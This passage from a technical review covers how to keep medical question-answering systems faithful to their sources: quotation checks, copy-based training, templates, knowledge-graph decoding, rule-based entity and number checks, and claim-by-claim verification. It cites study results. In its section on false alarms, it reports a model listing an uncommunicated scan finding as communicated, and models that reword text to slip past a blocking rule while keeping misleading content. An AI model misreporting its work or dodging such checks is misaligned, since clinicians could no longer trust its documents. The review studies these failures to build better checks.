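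The instructions caused part of the shortfall. The researchers had asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", which encourages a model to cut details. When they asked instead for a passage that supports every point in the claim, quotations became about a quarter longer. Claude Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5-mini's to 88.6%. Only GPT-4.1-mini's score fell.

Quotations were also less likely to fully support longer claims. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with a matching quotation, the quotations fully supported 59% of those under 25 words but 28% of those with at least 35 words, which made up more than half. GPT-5.4 did better at every length (81% and 72%, respectively), so shorter sentences would probably close only part of the gap between the models.

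### Can the judge be trusted?

All these figures depend on a language model to judge whether a quotation supports a claim. To test the model, two of the paper's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its labels. One agreed with the model on 91% of the pairs and the other on 89%, about as often as they agreed with each other (91%).

In most disagreements, the judge was stricter than the annotators. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs the judge had rated fully supported, but they also rated four or five of its 30 partially supported pairs as fully supported. If the judge was equally strict with all of Claude Opus 5's claims, the model's true score would be about 46% instead of 37%. The sample is too small for more than a rough correction.

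Two other judges ranked the models similarly but gave different percentages. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 38% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims fully supported, compared with 39% for GPT-5-mini and only 30% for Grok 4.3. All three judges, including GPT-5-mini itself, ranked GPT-5-mini first. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

The test was also easier than real use, since every question came from a guideline in the collection. Scores could be lower for questions that the sources do not answer.

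### Does asking for a quotation change the answer?

A model that must provide a quotation might read more carefully, or it might choose an answer because a quotation for it is easy to find. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials. Three models had to decide whether each trial accepted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither, or reply "unclear". Each model answered three times with a label alone and three times with a label and a quotation.

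Each quotation had to match a continuous passage in the abstract, ignoring differences in spacing. The three models then judged whether each quotation supported its label, and the last column gives the range of their verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, with quotation | Predictions judged supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.5% | 74–79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 91.0% | 48–59% |
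| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 72.5% | 67–74% |

Only Claude's loss was statistically significant. All three models abstained about two percentage points more often when they had to quote, which is too small a change to explain a loss of six points. Windisch and colleagues suggest that requiring a single unbroken quotation may have contributed. An abstract may mention localised and metastatic disease in different places, and such a quotation can't include both.

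Some faithful answers also count as errors in the accuracy figures. The correct labels came partly from the full articles, and some abstracts mention only metastatic disease even though the trial also accepted patients without metastases. A model that reported only what such an abstract contained would be marked wrong.

Between 97% and 99% of the quotations the models returned matched the abstract. Gemini had the highest accuracy, but its quotations gave the least support for its answers, so a right answer can come with poor evidence.

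The judgments of support were still useful as a filter. The researchers scored accuracy across the four categories on a scale from 0 to 1. When Claude had to quote, its answers scored 0.78 overall, but those whose quotations were judged supportive scored between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on the judge. The filter helped even when Claude judged its own quotations. A person still has to review the remaining answers, about three in ten for Claude.

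### Training a model to copy

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, tried to make answers consist mostly of source text. They had noticed that models copying more from their passages made fewer unsupported statements. This was only a correlation among six models, so they built a model, CopyPasteLLM, to test the idea.

They measure copying in two ways. If |A| is the number of words in the answer and |f| is the length of each copied run of words, then

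copy coverage = Σ|f| ÷ |A|

copy density = Σ|f|² ÷ |A|

Suppose a 20-word answer contains copied runs of ten and six words. Its coverage is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, and its density is (100 + 36) ÷ 20 = 6.8. If it had picked up the same 16 words one at a time, its coverage would still be 0.8, but its density would also be only 0.8. Density therefore separates real quotation from shared vocabulary. (In practice, the researchers count word fragments.)

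To create training examples, a model wrote six answers to each question. Three used ordinary prompts. The other three relied on copying:

- One put relevant source sentences in a sensible order.
- One added short links between the sentences.
- One went through repeated revision by a "writer" and a "reviewer" until it copied enough.

Programs removed poor answers, and another model compared the rest in pairs to find those that distorted the source least. The researchers then trained small open models to prefer the best answer that copied from the source over the alternatives. They needed only 365 questions and their passages.

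On FaithEval, a set of science questions whose passages contradict well-known facts, the CopyPasteLLM version of Llama 3 8B followed the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. The comparison favors CopyPasteLLM because 241 of its 365 training examples came from other FaithEval questions. Following such passages also has a drawback, since a model that follows its source this closely will copy a false one.

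PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical abstracts, is closer to ordinary medical use. The table compares CopyPasteLLM with an instruction to answer strictly from the context. The experts who wrote the correct answers agreed at once on the "clear" questions and had to discuss the "ambiguous" ones.

| Base model | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% → 87% | 49% → 51% |
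| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 85% | 46% → 45% |

Copying helped when one passage answered the question but barely helped when the evidence needed interpretation. Long and colleagues expected this, because an ambiguous abstract may contain no sentence that answers the question. They also warn that the method may work poorly when the context is incomplete.

More copying doesn't always produce better answers. A rival method called CoCoLex, which steers a model towards the source's words as it writes, had a typical coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, compared with 0.84 and 10 for CopyPasteLLM. Yet only 18% of CoCoLex's FaithEval responses included the expected answer, compared with 37% of CopyPasteLLM's. The researchers suspect "blind copying", in which a model reproduces the passage without answering the question.

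### Filling a template with source sentences

A template can guarantee that source text is copied exactly, which training only encourages. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system for a competition in which models answered questions about hospital records. The model Gemma 3 27B marked the relevant sentences in a patient's notes, then drafted a template to suit the question. A program inserted the marked sentences into the template unchanged, each with its number. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes VerbatimRAG, an open framework that also returns only text copied word for word from its sources.

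The published example shows how the model's framing can still go wrong. The question is about a man who had emergency surgery, and the template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:". Three sentences copied exactly from his notes follow. The first gives a reason, a ruptured aneurysm (a burst bulge in an artery). The second describes the operation, and the third describes his wound afterwards, which was healing well apart from a small open area. The template wrongly presents the state of the wound as a cause of the surgery.

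The competition also limited answers to 75 words. When a filled template was too long, the model rewrote it, which removed the guarantee. In this answer, the model cut the sentence about the wound to "See also" and a number.

The system scored 42.0% overall, against 30.7% for the organisers' baseline, which used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. It cited 57% of the sentences experts considered essential, while the baseline cited 22%. A program inserts the sentences exactly, but a model still has to choose them, and only 48% of those the system cited were essential, compared with 72% for the baseline.

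### Limiting output to a knowledge graph

The strictest method controls each word as the model writes it. Lopes and colleagues tried this in the 2025 BioASQ competition with Monarch, a knowledge graph that links genes, diseases and symptoms. Their program finds the entities in a question, looks up the facts connected to them, and arranges these facts in a tree of permitted word sequences. The model writes freely until it produces a special tag that opens a chain of facts. Between that tag and the closing tag, it can write only sequences that are in the tree.

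The restriction works through the model's probabilities. A model gives each possible next word fragment a score *z* and converts the scores as follows:

probability = e^*z* ÷ (sum of e^*z* over all fragments)

The program sets *z* to minus infinity for every forbidden fragment. Since e^−∞ is 0, the model can't choose it.

In the phase with expert snippets, the researchers compared this system with the same model working from the snippets alone. Their published scores imply the following numbers of correct answers.

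| Questions | Snippets alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Third batch, yes/no | 17 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Third batch, factoid | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Fourth batch, yes/no | 21 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Fourth batch, factoid | 9 of 22 | 11 of 22 |

The totals are 53 and 55 out of 90, so the graph made no clear difference. A version that also used medical ontologies (formal vocabularies of related terms) correctly answered only one of the 22 factoid questions in the fourth batch. The researchers blame the ontologies' format, which included only "is a" relations and left the model few useful paths. This version also sometimes returned a raw chain, such as "blinatumomab -> targets -> B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia", when the question needed a direct answer.

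Better engineering might fix those faults, but the graph would still be separate from the snippets, so a fact could obey the restriction without appearing in any snippet. Triples also usually lack room for qualifiers, so the restriction could force the model to make an unqualified claim such as "drug X – treats – atrial fibrillation".

A graph may also contain too little to answer the question. *ReGraM* (2026) describes a medical system that answers only from verified facts when it finds at least ten. When it finds fewer, a model proposes new triples from permitted entities and relations, and a reviewing step checks them. These triples have the right form but may never have been shown to be true. Graphs may be more useful in training. *MedJudgeRAG* (2026) reports that a knowledge graph helped more as training material than when the model had to write it out before answering, because writing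 it out produced more invalid outputs.

### Quoting enough, and knowing when not to

Placing quotations beside claims is the most practical of the four methods for most medical systems. It works with any capable model, and checking the quotations against the source takes almost no computation and reliably catches invented ones. Readers can also compare a claim with its evidence without opening another document.

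Their main weakness is lost context. Suppose a model writes "Drug X may have reduced stroke compared with warfarin" and quotes those words from the fictitious trial. The quotation matches the source and fully supports the claim, but it leaves out the age limit stated before it and the exclusion of people with severe kidney disease stated after it. A judge shown only the quotation can't detect either omission. Zhang and colleagues' judge works this way, so their count of 115 claims with inflated scope is probably too low.

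To reduce the risk of a quotation leaving out an exclusion, software can extend the quotation to the full sentence and show the sentences on either side. This won't help if the exclusion is in another paragraph, and longer quotations take longer to read. A check of whether the source supports the claim should therefore compare the claim with the whole snippet as well as the quotation.

Requiring a quotation for every statement would also block some good answers. The rule should allow a simple calculation if the model cites the numbers it used, and it should exempt statements that evidence is missing, because a model can't quote what the snippets don't contain.

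## Checking entities, numbers and qualifiers by rule

A quotation check covers only the words the model copied. A program can also check some of the model's own wording, because medical answers contain many names and numbers that must match the source. If an answer mentions a drug that appears in none of the snippets, the model probably took it from its training data. Similar rules can check for changed doses, missing hedges and dropped patient groups.

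Most of these rules run in a fraction of a second, give the same result every time, and point to the exact word at fault. But they mostly compare words, so they can pass a badly wrong answer and flag a good one.

### Comparing entities

The basic check has four steps:

1. Find the entities in the answer and in the snippets. Software known as a named-entity recogniser does this by marking phrases that look like drugs, diseases or other medical items.
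2. Convert each entity to a standard code, so that synonyms count as the same thing. Doses have no code, so the program puts them in a standard form instead ("5mg" and "0.005 g" both become "5 mg").
3. Compare the two sets.
4. Flag every entity in the answer that is missing from the snippets.

The codes usually come from one of two medical vocabularies. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines many vocabularies and gives each concept one identifier, which "aspirin", "ASA" and "acetylsalicylic acid" all share. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records, gives each concept a numeric code and a place in a hierarchy. A program can use the hierarchy to detect some claims that are broader than the source. For example, if the snippet is about viral pneumonia and the answer is about pneumonia, the answer's code is above the snippet's, because viral pneumonia is listed as a type of pneumonia.

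Without codes, a faithful paraphrase can look like an invention. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give the example of two medical summaries, a better one that used synonyms such as "heart attack" and a worse one that invented conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more faithful, plain matching gave the better summary 0.27 and the worse one 0.30. Mapping terms to UMLS raised the scores to 0.47 and 0.35. The effect was much smaller on 50 PubMed articles, where mapping raised the average score by only 0.007, perhaps because most summaries reuse the article's own terms.

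### Entity precision and recall

Two scores describe the result of the comparison:

entity precision = answer entities found in the snippets ÷ all answer entities

entity recall = snippet entities found in the answer ÷ all snippet entities

Low precision suggests that the model added something, and low recall suggests that it left something out. The worked answer was "Drug X 5 mg once daily prevents stroke in people with atrial fibrillation and is safe in kidney disease." It has five entities: drug X, 5 mg, stroke, atrial fibrillation and kidney disease. All five occur in the snippet, so

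entity precision = 5 ÷ 5 = 100%

The faithful answer in the first section also scores 100%, so precision doesn't distinguish it from the worked answer. The worked answer's errors are all omissions or mistakes in the words around the entities.

Recall does slightly better because the worked answer omits warfarin, the sixth entity in the snippet. The worked answer's recall is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, while the faithful answer scores 100%. A strict program might also treat "kidney disease" and "severe kidney disease" as different entities and flag the first, but many programs would ignore the word "severe".

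Low recall is often harmless in a short answer. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) reports a recall of 6.4% for an older model's summaries of whole articles. Recall is more useful if the program counts only the entities the answer needs, such as the drug, its comparator and the outcome.

The scores also depend on the text used for comparison. In the same paper, 62.5% of the entities in the summaries appeared in the source article, but only 28.2% in the reference summary. *DischargeSim* (2025) and *SafeLLM* (2026) compute entity scores against a reference text. This is a reasonable test of whether an answer covers the expected points, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because a reference can omit details that are in the source.

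### Rules for doses and qualifiers

Other rules can check some of the words around the entities. The table shows seven of these rules applied to the worked answer, each with a faithful wording that it could wrongly flag.

| Rule | What the program does | Result for the worked answer | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose frequency | Converts frequencies to doses per day and compares them for the same drug | Flags "once daily" | "10 mg a day" for 5 mg twice daily |
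| Number and unit | Looks for each of the answer's numbers, with its unit, in the snippet | No flag, since 5 mg is right | "About 2%", calculated from 4 of 206 |
| Negation | Checks whether words such as "no" and "without" apply to the same entities in both texts | No flag | "Failed to reduce" for "did not reduce" |
| Hedge | Requires a hedge in the answer if the snippet has one | Flags "prevents" | "The evidence is too weak to be sure" for "may" |
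| Population | Requires the snippet's limits on age, sex or stage of disease | Flags the missing "aged 65 or over" | "Older adults" |
| Comparator | Requires the treatment named after "compared with" or "versus" | Flags the missing warfarin | "Fewer strokes", if the question already mentions warfarin |
| Exclusion | Flags claims about a group that the snippet lists as excluded | Flags "safe in kidney disease" | "The trial has no results for severe kidney disease" |

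Together, the rules flag five faults that entity precision missed. A further rule could look for the missing 12-month time span.

Each rule also needs to compare the claim with the right part of the snippet. Suppose the snippet added that the other group took warfarin once daily. A rule that searched the whole snippet for "once daily" would find it and accept the wrong dose of drug X. The program therefore has to link each dose to its drug, which is difficult in long sentences with several treatments.

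Some words also change meaning with context. "Pulmonary embolism was excluded" means the patient did not have a clot in the lung, while "people with severe kidney disease were excluded" means the trial did not study them. If a negation rule treats both as "absent", it may flag the kidney claim for the wrong reason. Similarly, "may" is a hedge in "may have reduced stroke" but gives permission in "patients may take the tablets with food".

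The rules about population and comparator are likely to raise the most false alarms, because good short answers often leave out details already given in the question. A program can avoid some of these false alarms by searching the question as well as the answer. For example, if the question is about an 80-year-old, the answer may not need to repeat the trial's age limit.

Word lists can't measure the strength of a hedge either. If the snippet has "may" and the answer has "probably", the rule passes the answer because both contain a hedge, even though the answer sounds more certain than its source.

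### How exact a number must be

Numbers look like the easiest items to check, but faithful answers often round or convert them. Katwe and colleagues therefore accept a number in any of four cases:

- It is identical after formatting, as with "2,500" and "2.5K".
- It is within 5% of a number in the source.
- It follows from the source by arithmetic, such as a total of two figures.
- It is the same date or time in different words.

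The 5% allowance suits a phrase such as "about 2.5 million people", but it is risky for doses and statistics. It would accept 104 mg in place of 100 mg, and a P value of 0.049 in place of 0.051, although many readers treat 0.05 as the cutoff for statistical significance.

A fixed allowance can be worse. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) describes a check on patient descriptions that accepts numbers differing by less than 0.5. That would hardly matter for a patient's age, but the same rule would accept a dose halved from 0.5 mg to 0.25 mg.

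Arithmetic can also produce accidental matches. The worked example's snippet contains seven different numbers, and adding, subtracting and multiplying each of the 21 possible pairs gives 63 results. A program that accepted any of them would pass "drug X 20 mg", because 20 is the dose (5) multiplied by the number of strokes in the drug X group (4). The program should allow only calculations that make sense, such as dividing the number of strokes by the number of people in the same group. For doses, an exact match after converting units is safer.

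Some numbers can also be checked against each other. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes software that checks counts, percentages, denominators and totals in clinical trial reports. For example, a subgroup can't contain more people than the group it belongs to. When a number fails, the software reports the expected and observed values and their place in the table. In the worked example, the two groups of 206 add up to the 412 people in the trial, as they should. These checks can also find some errors in the snippet itself, but not a mistyped dose, because nothing else in the snippet depends on the dose.

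### When every word matches but the meaning is wrong

An answer can satisfy all seven rules and still reverse the result. Here is an example based on the same fictitious trial:

> Compared with drug X 5 mg twice daily, warfarin may have reduced stroke in adults aged 65 or over with atrial fibrillation. The trial excluded people with severe kidney disease.

Entity precision and recall are both 100%. The dose, hedge, population and exclusion all match, and the answer mentions warfarin. But the answer attributes to warfarin the benefit that the snippet attributes to drug X.

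To catch this, a program has to compare relations between entities. Katwe and colleagues extract the subject, verb and object of each statement. The snippet gives "drug X – reduced – stroke", and the answer gives "warfarin – reduced – stroke". To recognise paraphrases, their program turns each relation into a vector and accepts pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85 instead of requiring an exact match. *CuraView* (2026) warns that a sentence with an error in a number, dose or negation can remain semantically close to the original. The most important errors can therefore still receive high similarity scores.

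Katwe and colleagues found that 51.8% of the errors they counted in medical summaries involved relations, 28.4% entities and 19.8% quantities. These shares may not be typical of current models, because the summaries came from small, older systems and included a set in which the researchers had deliberately swapped numbers and reversed relations. Still, a check limited to names and numbers would have missed many of the errors.

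### When the codes are wrong

Assigning codes itself introduces errors, especially if a language model does it. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Newer models have since replaced all three.

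The models chose the correct code only 30% to 45% of the time, even when the researchers had marked the phrases for them. Between 14% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the current US edition. The phrases they handled worst were mostly short abbreviations, many for routine blood measurements.

| Error | Example | Can a program detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | The number breaks SNOMED CT's own formatting rules | Usually |
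| Outdated code | The code existed in an earlier release | Yes, by checking the current release |
| Code from another edition | A code from the UK's National Health Service in US records | Yes, by checking the edition |
| Code from another vocabulary | A laboratory code for tumour size, assigned to a measure of red blood cells | Yes, by looking it up in SNOMED CT |
| Real code for the wrong concept | "Oriented to person, time and place" for a patient oriented in only one of these ways | No |

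The last example came from the commercial program that the researchers used to label their data, and a language model then removed it. Invented codes are the easiest to catch, because the final digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit that a program can calculate from the others. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the badly formed codes had the wrong check digit.

Invented codes almost disappeared when the models chose from a list of the five SNOMED CT concepts that a search found closest to each phrase. Two of the three models invented one code each, and GPT-5.2 invented none. The effect on overall quality is less clear. F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, fell from 44–61% to 19–23%, but a score for how closely the labelled text overlaps with the correct labels for each concept rose from 5–9% to 12–15%. The models did far worse on both measures than KIRI,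 an open-source dictionary-based program, which scored 78% and 50%.

These accuracy figures call for some caution because the researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and an automatic system produced many of the "correct" labels. The count of non-existent codes does not depend on those labels.

An answer can still match its snippets when a code is wrong, for example if the program gives "MCV" the same wrong code in both texts. Errors occur when the program gives one concept two codes, which causes a false alarm, or gives two concepts the same code, which hides a mistake in the answer. A dictionary is safer than a language model for assigning codes because it can't invent them and gives the same phrase the same code each time. The program can also treat two entities as the same if their wording matches, even if their codes differ.

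### How many errors the rules find

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, tested both exact and approximate checks in HAIMEDA, a system for writing reports on damaged medical devices. A small Llama 3 model drafts each section from the case information, and the system compares the draft with that information. It checks dates, numbers and identifiers by matching patterns, so it can accept "03.11.2024" as a match for "2024-11-03" but not a different date. It compares whole statements by combining five similarity measures, including shared words and how close the statements' vectors are.

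The researchers planted false details in some reports and removed important information from others, with 100 test runs for each type of check.

| What the system checked | Method | False details found | Missing information found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

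Even the pattern matching missed 17% of the false details. An exact comparison of the right two dates can't go wrong, so the program probably made its mistakes earlier, by failing to recognise an item or matching it with the wrong one. When whole statements are compared, a plausible false sentence can be almost as similar to the source as a true paraphrase.

The tests included correct statements, but the paper does not report how many the system wrongly flagged. The usefulness of the checks can't be judged from the detection rates alone, since a program that flagged everything would also detect every false statement. The system accepted a statement as a match if its combined similarity was above 45% and the five measures agreed well enough. A higher threshold would catch more false statements but also flag more true ones.

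A stricter design reduces every statement to the same few parts before comparing it. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built such a checker for hospital summaries. It splits the summary and the patient's record into propositions of the form

(entity, attribute, value, time)

such as (metoprolol, dosage, 50 mg daily, on discharge). It maps the entities to standard codes, and pairs each proposition in the summary with the most similar one in the record. Similarity only selects the pair. Six fixed checks then decide whether the record supports the proposition.

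| Check | Record | Summary that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Treated for pneumonia | No evidence of pneumonia |
| Number | Creatinine 2.1 mg/dL | Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL |
| Time | Fever persisted until discharge | Fever resolved before discharge |
| Mutual exclusion | Any | Intubated and breathing room air unaided at the same time |
| Implication | Pneumonia treated with antibiotics | Pneumonia, with no mention of antibiotics |
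| Presence | Antibiotics for three days | No mention of antibiotics |

In 104 summaries with 3,786 propositions, the checker recognised supported propositions with 89% precision and 82% recall. The main purpose of such a checker is to find unsupported propositions, so it helps to work out all four results from the published figures.

| | Supported by the record | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the checker | 2,340 | 288 |
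| Flagged by the checker | 502 | 656 |

The checker caught 656 of 944 unsupported propositions, or 69%. Of its 1,158 flags, 43% were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 79%, but a program that passed everything would have been right 75% of the time, because most propositions were supported. Clinicians reviewed the extracted propositions before the checks, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

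The implication rule can raise false alarms. If a summary correctly mentions pneumonia but omits the antibiotics, the rule can mark the true statement about pneumonia as unsupported. The rule also has exceptions, such as viral pneumonia.

Zeba and colleagues removed one check at a time to measure how much each one contributed. The number check appeared to matter most, because recall fell from 82% to 66% without it. This drop is hard to reconcile with the method they describe, in which a proposition counts as supported only if it passes every check. Removing a check should let more propositions through, so recall could only rise or stay the same. The results are therefore weak evidence about which checks matter.

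None of the six checks covers hedges, comparators or exclusions, and the four-part format, like a triple, has no place for them. The format suits hospital records, where most statements describe one patient's condition or treatment. It would need extra fields for trial findings, covering at least the population, comparator and degree of certainty.

### Counting unsupported facts in emergency summaries

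Researchers can also use rules to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, because rules can check far more text than doctors could read. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to summarise how ill patients were at 100,000 visits to one medical centre's emergency departments. They then used the summaries to predict which patients would return and need admission.

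A program searched the summaries for statements about the patient's conditions, medications, measurements and procedures. It counted a fact as unsupported if the summary asserted it but the program could not match it to the patient's structured data or to a summary of the notes. To reduce false alarms, the program ignored

- negated and hypothetical statements;
- risks and diagnoses that the doctor was only considering;
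- family history;
- procedures that the patient had refused.

It also allowed some common inferences, such as anaemia from low haemoglobin and hypertension from raised blood pressure.

| Model | Summaries with an unsupported fact | Unsupported facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.2% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 0.28 |

Most of the unsupported facts were conditions. Liu and colleagues suggest that more capable models write more specific summaries and so have more chances to add an unsupported detail. This remains a guess, because they compared only two models and the difference was small.

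The exclusions make the count cleaner but also hide errors. If a summary falsely stated that a patient had no chest pain, the program would skip the statement because it is negated. The allowed inferences can also hide overstatements, because blood pressure often rises in an emergency department and one high reading is not normally enough to diagnose hypertension. Conversely, the program could count a fact from the original notes as unsupported if the summary of the notes had left it out. The researchers did not have doctors check the flags, and they describe the measure as a screening signal, not a definitive rate.

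This kind of count is therefore better for comparing versions of one system than for estimating its true error rate. Even then, a new version could appear to improve just by writing shorter summaries or using more negated statements, which the program ignores.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm does little harm if it only changes a number in a report, but more if the rule blocks an answer or sends it to a doctor. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The models read invented patient records and used software tools to write documents, such as a summary of who had been told about a scan result. In 43 of the 91 test cases, one document contained a misleading statement.

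The system checked each document against eleven fixed rules before saving it. For example, any cited report had to exist and be current. In one case, a scan had found a clot in a patient's lung, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctors. According to an X-ray report from the previous day, someone had phoned them about a different finding. In its summary of the scan, the model GLM-5.3 tried to list that finding as communicated. A rule blocked this because the cited report belonged to another examination.

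The share of attempts with at least one serious error was 19.4% without the rules and 16.7% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5, so the rules may have made no difference. The rules did not cover certainty or negation, which the researchers left to a second language model. Errors in certainty or negation were the most common, at 30% of all serious errors. Adding the second model lowered the share of attempts with a serious error to 13.2%.

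Of the 196 blocks made by the rules alone, only 71 (36%) prevented an error. Half of the false alarms came from one rule, which rejected any claim about the status of a task or report if no other rule covered it. Rejecting claims by default in this way makes every gap in the other rules a source of false alarms.

The false alarms did not noticeably reduce how many tasks the models completed, because each model could revise a blocked document and try again. But 24% of the attempts in which a block was justified still contained a serious error after revision, whether the rules were used alone or with the second model. Sometimes the model removed the words that had triggered the block but kept the misleading content. A system should therefore check the whole answer again after a correction.

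False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags as models improve. Suppose a rule flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of sound ones. The table applies these rates to 100 claims.

| Wrong claims | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |

The radiology results are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest rate of serious errors before the rules were applied, and only 4 of the 35 blocks on its work were justified, compared with 11 of 15 for Gemma-4-31B, a small open model.

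It makes sense to block automatically only on rules that are rarely wrong, such as those that catch a citation to a missing snippet or a drug name that appears in neither the question nor the snippets. Rules about hedges, populations and comparators can send the claim for a closer check instead.

### Rules about medicine instead of the source

A rule can also encode medical knowledge. Su (2025), in *MedRule-KG*, used such rules to judge whether two drugs are safe together:

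- The pair is unsafe if one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down the other.
- The pair is unsafe if both drugs prolong the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle.
- Otherwise, the model must not label the pair unsafe.

The test had 90 drug pairs, based on tables from the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper does not name the language model.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
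| Descriptions of the drugs only | 76.7% |
| Facts about the drugs and the three rules in the prompt | 90.0% |
| The same, with a program that corrects the model's label | 100.0% |

The design guarantees the perfect score, because Su used the three rules to decide the correct labels and the program changes any label that breaks them. Accuracy would reach 100% even if the model guessed at random. The 90.0% figure is uncertain because the paper reports 12 wrong "unsafe" labels at that stage, which would make accuracy 78 out of 90, or 86.7%. A second paper, *MedRule-KG* (Su, 2026), gives the same three accuracy figures but describes the 90 tasks and the rules differently.

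Such a program can give useful safety warnings, but it does not check faithfulness. Suppose a snippet reports a trial in which people took two drugs together at reduced doses and had no serious reactions, although one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other. A faithful answer would report that result, but the program would change the verdict to "unsafe", making the answer contradict its source. As in the heroin example, any warning should be separate from the report of the trial.

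## Checking each claim against the snippet

The answer in the previous section credited warfarin with drug X's benefit but passed every rule because its words matched the snippet. To catch that error, a checker has to judge whether the snippet entails the claim. Checkers usually judge one claim at a time, since a single verdict on a whole answer can hide a dangerous statement among several good ones.

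The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with evidence, usually the snippet it cites.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Delete or rewrite the claims that fail, or abstain if nothing useful remains.

The first section treated the example answer ("Drug X 5 mg once daily prevents stroke in people with atrial fibrillation and is safe in kidney disease") as two claims. Counting the dose as a separate claim makes three, and the fictitious trial supports none of them.

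| Claim | What the snippet contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The dose of drug X is 5 mg once daily | 5 mg twice daily | Contradicted |
| Drug X prevents stroke in people with atrial fibrillation | It "may have reduced" stroke compared with warfarin in people aged 65 or over | Not addressed, because the claim goes further |
| Drug X is safe in kidney disease | No safety results, and no patients with severe kidney disease | Not addressed |

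This answer scores 0 ÷ 3 = 0% on *MedRAGChecker*'s faithfulness measure, but its hallucination rate is just 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 33% because that measure counts only contradicted claims.

Some checkers add a label for claims like the second one. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which checks citations in scientific papers, uses "partially supported" for a claim that has some basis in the source but overgeneralises it, extends it beyond its scope or overstates its strength. It grades this as a minor error. That grade can be too mild in medicine, because the claim about stroke could lead a doctor to treat patients quite unlike those in the trial.

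More labels don't always make a check stricter. Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot (2026), in *Reason and Verify*, sort statements into eight categories and count four of them as faithful. One of the four covers statements that add correct details from outside the documents, and another covers correct conclusions that the documents don't support at all. Both would be unfaithful under the definition used here, so answers with many unsupported additions could still score high on their scale.

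### How splitting can change a claim

Developers tested early splitting methods on biographies, where a sentence such as "She was born in Lyon in 1950" divides into facts that stand alone. The facts in a medical sentence depend more on their conditions and context. The table uses made-up sentences to show four ways a split can go wrong.

| Sentence in the answer | Result of a bad split | Problem |
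|---|---|---|
| Drug X may have reduced stroke in adults aged 65 or over. | "Drug X reduced stroke." | The claim has lost its hedge and population |
| If your potassium rises, stop taking drug X. | "Stop taking drug X." | Conditional advice has become unconditional |
| The snippets do not show whether drug X is safe in kidney disease. | "Drug X is safe in kidney disease." | An abstention has become the claim it avoided |
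| Compared with drug X, warfarin may have reduced stroke. | "The trial compared drug X with warfarin." "A drug may have reduced stroke." | Both parts are true, but the sentence was false |

The first three splits can make a checker reject a sound sentence. The fourth is more dangerous because it hides a reversed result and gives no one a reason to look again.

Splitting text by fixed rules avoids invented claims. Khan and colleagues' program cuts at the ends of sentences, at semicolons, and at words such as "because" and "however", then rejoins any fragment that makes no sense alone. It gives the same result every time, but cutting at "because" can separate a cause from its effect. "Strokes fell because people took drug X" would become "strokes fell" and "people took drug X", and a checker could approve both without judging whether the drug was the cause.

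Language models split answers into claims more flexibly. *MedRAGChecker* trains small models to write each claim as a triple, such as "ibuprofen – may cause – gastrointestinal bleeding". The relation keeps the hedge "may", but triples still have no place for a dose or an age limit. Made-up claims were rare, at 6%, and the most common fault was splitting answers too finely. The paper calls this fault benign. That may be true for simple statements about side effects, but it can also separate a result from its comparator.

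Each claim should include the population, dose, comparator, time span and hedge that limit its result, even if this makes the claim long. The judge should also receive the original sentence so that it can detect when the split has changed the meaning.

### Which text to check against

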